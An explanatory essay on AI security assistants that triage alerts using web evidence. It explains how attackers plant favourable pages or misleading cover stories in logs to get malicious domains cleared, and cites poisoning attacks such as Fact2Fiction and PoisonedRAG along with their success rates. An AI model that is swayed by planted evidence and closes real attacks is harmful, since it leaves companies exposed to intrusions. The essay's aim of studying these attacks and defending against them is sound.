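Even if a page that says the laptop's domain is safe passes every check on its source, the assistant still has to decide how much weight to give it. That depends on how often attackers publish pages like it, which no single page can show.

### When a favourable page is good evidence

Suppose a detector flags 10,000 domains, of which 9,000 are malicious. Favourable pages, which describe a legitimate use for the domain, exist for 10% of the harmless domains and 0.1% of the malicious ones. An assistant that looks up all 10,000 will find favourable pages for 100 harmless domains and 9 malicious ones. Finding such a page therefore cuts the probability that a domain is malicious from 90% to 9/109, or about 8%.

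Now suppose attackers plant pages for 10% of their domains. The assistant finds favourable pages for 100 harmless domains and 900 malicious ones, so the probability that a domain with a favourable page is malicious stays at 90%. The page is no longer evidence either way, even if its wording is the same.

Bayes' rule gives the general result:

$$\frac{P(\text{malicious}\mid\text{page})}{P(\text{harmless}\mid\text{page})}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{a}{h}$$

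Here $p$ is the probability that the domain is malicious before the search, $a$ is the share of malicious domains with a favourable page, and $h$ is the share of harmless domains with one. With $p$ at 90% and $h$ at 10%, the result depends on $a$:

| Malicious domains with a favourable page | Chance that a domain with such a page is malicious |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8% |
| 1% | 47% |
| 5% | 82% |
| 10% | 90% |
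| 20% | 95% |

These numbers are illustrative, but they show that a little planting is enough to make a favourable page unreliable. At a planting rate of 1%, the page leaves the assistant with close to even odds, and at 20%, a favourable page is a reason for suspicion.

A company can't measure $a$ once and rely on the result, because $a$ depends on what assistants do. If assistants close alerts because of favourable pages, attackers have a reason to publish more. $a$ is also an average across attackers. Groups that don't plant pages lower it, which protects a group that plants one for every domain it uses.

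Even an 8% probability of an attack may be too high to close an alert. If an analyst's review costs $r$, a missed intrusion costs $d$, and the analyst always recognises a real attack, closing the alert makes sense only when the probability of an attack is below $r/d$. At 8%, that means a missed intrusion must cost less than 12.5 times as much as a review.

It is easy to set this threshold badly without noticing. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) trained a small model to triage simulated alerts by rewarding correct verdicts. The rewards made closing an alert worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack was below 40%. Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts about attack types it had never seen. Afterwards, it wrongly closed between 43% and 86% of them across six runs. Canale suspects that the rewards caused the increase but couldn't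 confirm it.

### Three rules for using web evidence

Letting any credible page close an alert is too risky for an assistant that works unsupervised. There are three stricter rules to choose from.

| Rule | Planted page about an attacker's domain | Honest page about a small firm's domain |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages can raise suspicion but can't help close an alert | Has no effect | Has no effect, so the firm needs other evidence or an analyst |
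| A page can help close an alert only if evidence the attacker doesn't write supports it | Fails unless the attacker also gets past the other checks | Helps close the alert if the checks agree |
| The assistant answers "unknown" and passes the case on | Reaches an analyst, who might believe it | Reaches an analyst, who can clear the firm |

The second rule is the best default, and the verdict should be "unknown" when the other checks are missing or disagree. A favourable page also describes only a domain's owner or purpose, so IOBHunter keeps a legitimate site blocked if there is solid evidence that attackers are using it.

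Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, give evidence for requiring more proof to close an alert than to escalate it. They replayed four days of recorded company logs that included a staged attack and had GPT-4.1 agents judge 1,247 alerts. Five common agent designs missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the 225 attack alerts. Empty searches were a large part of the problem. One design dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned records.

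The researchers' own system, AIDA, dismisses an alert only if there is positive evidence that the activity is harmless or the investigation has been thorough enough. One agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it and a third decides. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, while the other designs sent 8.5–14.0%. The extra work was mostly worthwhile, since the published rates imply that about 218 of the roughly 230 escalated alerts were real attacks.

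AIDA changes several things at once, so the stricter rule may not explain all of the improvement. All but five of the attack alerts came from scans of a website, and the agents had no access to the web. An assistant with web access would need an even stricter version of the rule, because a planted page looks like positive evidence that a domain is harmless.

Canale tested a fixed policy that limits what the model may decide. The riskiest alerts go straight to analysts, and the model can close the others only if it states a confidence of at least 0.9. Without such a policy, models removed about 90% of false positives but also left 31–44% of detected attacks with no alert. In a complete system with the policy and better detectors, Google's Gemini 4 cut false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. Only 25 of the 127 detected attacks depended on its verdict, and it lost none of them. In three new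 simulations, it lost four attacks.

The simulated company had near-perfect logs, so a real company should expect worse results. The confidence requirement is the weaker half of the policy because Canale's fine-tuned models gave every answer a confidence of 0.9, and a model misled by a planted page may report equally high confidence.

### Evidence the attacker doesn't write

An assistant could check the laptop's domain against several sources that don't depend on anyone's description of it.

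| Source | What it might reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The company's traffic records | Connections at fixed intervals, or large uploads at night | Attackers can make their traffic resemble update checks |
| Passive DNS, a history of the addresses a domain has pointed to | Whether the domain ever used the network named in the page | Attackers can rent space on the same network |
| A sandbox, an isolated machine for running suspicious files | What the program does | Malware can stay inactive when it detects a sandbox |
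| Registration data | A domain created last week for a supposedly long-established service | An expired domain can look old after a new owner buys it |
| Certificate records | Other domains that share the certificate | A valid certificate doesn't show that the owner is honest |

Reviewers at the vendor that Liu and colleagues studied use similar evidence. They check whether only malware connects to a domain and whether the domain points to "bullet-proof" hosting, which ignores abuse complaints. Registration data has become less useful for identifying domain owners because privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR have made more records anonymous.

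If these checks find nothing, that is weak evidence of safety. Liu and colleagues could confirm that the domain was still doing something malicious in 1,281 (53%) of the 2,418 complaints that the reviewers rejected, so a check for current activity alone could have missed nearly half of them.

Even the company's own logs contain text that the attacker wrote. In Canale's simulation, a model played an attacker who could choose the name of a program, the command that started it or the reason given for a request. Instructions to the triage model rarely worked, but it was misled by cover stories such as a claim that a team had authorised a debugging tool for an urgent repair. An assistant should therefore give more weight to what the system measured, such as the time and size of a transfer, than to any explanation in the same log entry.

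A favourable page can still be useful because it contains claims the assistant can test. If a page attributes the connection to a browser extension, the assistant can check whether the laptop has that extension. If the extension is missing, the analyst has a reason to investigate further.

No web page should lead to a permanent exception without a person's approval. The fake post by Jia and colleagues advised readers to create exceptions in their monitoring system for the extension's program. Such an exception could also hide the attacker's later activity.

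### What it costs to ignore harmless explanations

Detectors make many mistakes that the web can correct, which is a reason to let favourable pages change a verdict. The vendor in Liu and colleagues' study receives about 20,000 false-positive reports a year and accepts 98% of them. If an assistant ignores favourable pages, a person has to find and read them.

This is a good reason to search for such pages, but the 98% applies only to complaints. The vendor makes 1.6 million detections a day and receives roughly one complaint for every 29,000. Customers never notice many of the mistakes and fix others locally without reporting them, so the true error rate could be much higher than the complaint rate. Still, an assistant that investigates alerts can't assume that 98% of them are false.

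The assistant should start from the track record of the detector that raised the alert. The vendor's general-purpose detectors flag about 5,000 domains a day and drew 8,518 complaints over six years, while its detectors for domains that imitate well-known names flag about 8,000 a day and drew 830. The assistant should pay more attention to harmless explanations when the alert comes from a detector with many complaints.

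A company can reduce the harm from blocking without letting web pages close alerts. A favourable page could move a case up the analysts' queue, so that a blocked supplier waits an hour instead of a week. Liu and colleagues also recommend blocking only the malicious traffic to a hacked website, which would leave the owner's e-mail and other services working.

### Planted accusations

If web pages can raise suspicion but never lower it, planted pages that call a harmless service dangerous have more influence on the verdict. Copied detections can make the accusation look well supported.

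Accusations, too, are good evidence only while false ones are rare, and an attacker can make false ones common for a chosen target. An accusation should therefore be enough to start an investigation, but blocking a service the company relies on should also require independent evidence, unless waiting would do more damage than a wrong block.

Investigating accusations also takes up analysts' time. A company could limit this by grouping all alerts based on the same accusation into one case, so that each copy of a false claim doesn't start a new investigation.

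### Automated fact-checking

Schlichtkrull recommends that the agent fact-check by choosing which claims are worth checking, searching for evidence, assessing the sources, deciding what to believe and explaining its decision to the user.

On average, his 19 models relayed 88.6% of the misleading documents. That share fell to 39% when he added a sentence refuting each document, 15% when he added a critical note on its source, and 5% when he added both.

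But he wrote both the notes and the refutations himself, and he reports that the best automatic systems correctly verify only 60–65% of real-world claims. Suppose a checker is right 65% of the time about both true and false claims, and it confirms that the laptop's domain is harmless. If attackers plant pages so often that the page itself is worthless as evidence, the checker's confirmation would lower the probability that the domain is malicious only from 90% to 83%. The extra searches also add cost and delay.

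Schlichtkrull recommends searching databases of earlier fact-checks because false claims often recur. This could catch an old virus hoax but won't help with a domain registered last week.

Attackers can also poison the evidence that a fact-checker finds. *Fact2Fiction* (2025) describes an attack on systems that split a claim into smaller questions and search for each one. The attack plants evidence for those questions as well as the main claim. Against two such systems, it had success rates 8.9–21.2% higher than PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack that targets only the main claim. Similarly, a security assistant checking the page about the laptop's domain might search for the maker of the browser extension and find another page the attacker wrote.

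Asking an assistant to review its own verdict is no substitute for limiting what a web page can change. In Tsegai and colleagues' study, one design changed 95 verdicts after reviewing them, correcting 16 mistakes and turning 79 right answers into wrong ones.

### Testing an assistant with planted pages

A security team can replay old alerts with planted pages, as suggested earlier, in a closed copy of the system without publishing anything. The test should include real attacks, honest pages, and harmless services with pages that falsely describe them as malicious.

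The team should run every alert with and without the page. In Canale's simulation, a small Gemini model closed 19 of 46 attack cases before the attacker tried to influence it. Without that baseline, a tester would have blamed the planted text for many ordinary mistakes.

Test pages can also be too easy to catch. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, found that the code for PoisonedRAG puts the target question at the start of every planted passage. Removing the question left 93% of the passages in the search results but raised the miss rate of one published filter from 19% to 76%. At least 8 of the 21 published evaluations they surveyed used passages with this giveaway. A team's test pages shouldn't repeat the assistant's query word for word or differ noticeably in length from genuine pages.

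Kumar and Sahaym also warn against judging a filter by how well it ranks planted documents above genuine ones. After they padded the planted documents to a normal length, their own filter still scored 0.953 out of 1 on this ranking, but it missed 98.6% of the planted documents at the threshold it would actually use. The team should therefore test the exact settings it plans to use, and report both how many genuine pages the filter rejects and how many planted ones it misses.

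Real attackers may try more than once, so testers should be able to rewrite a page after seeing the verdict, up to a fixed number of attempts. In Canale's simulation, cover stories got 22% of the remaining attack cases closed on the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. The tests should also include attack types that nobody used to tune the assistant.

A small test can make a system look safer than it is. When Canale's attacker targeted the complete system, it failed to hide any of seven attacks, but an attacker with a true success rate of 35% would still get that result about one time in twenty. To rule out a success rate above 1% with the same confidence, a team would need about 300 tests in which the attacker never succeeds. The team should repeat the tests whenever the vendor changes the model or the search tool.
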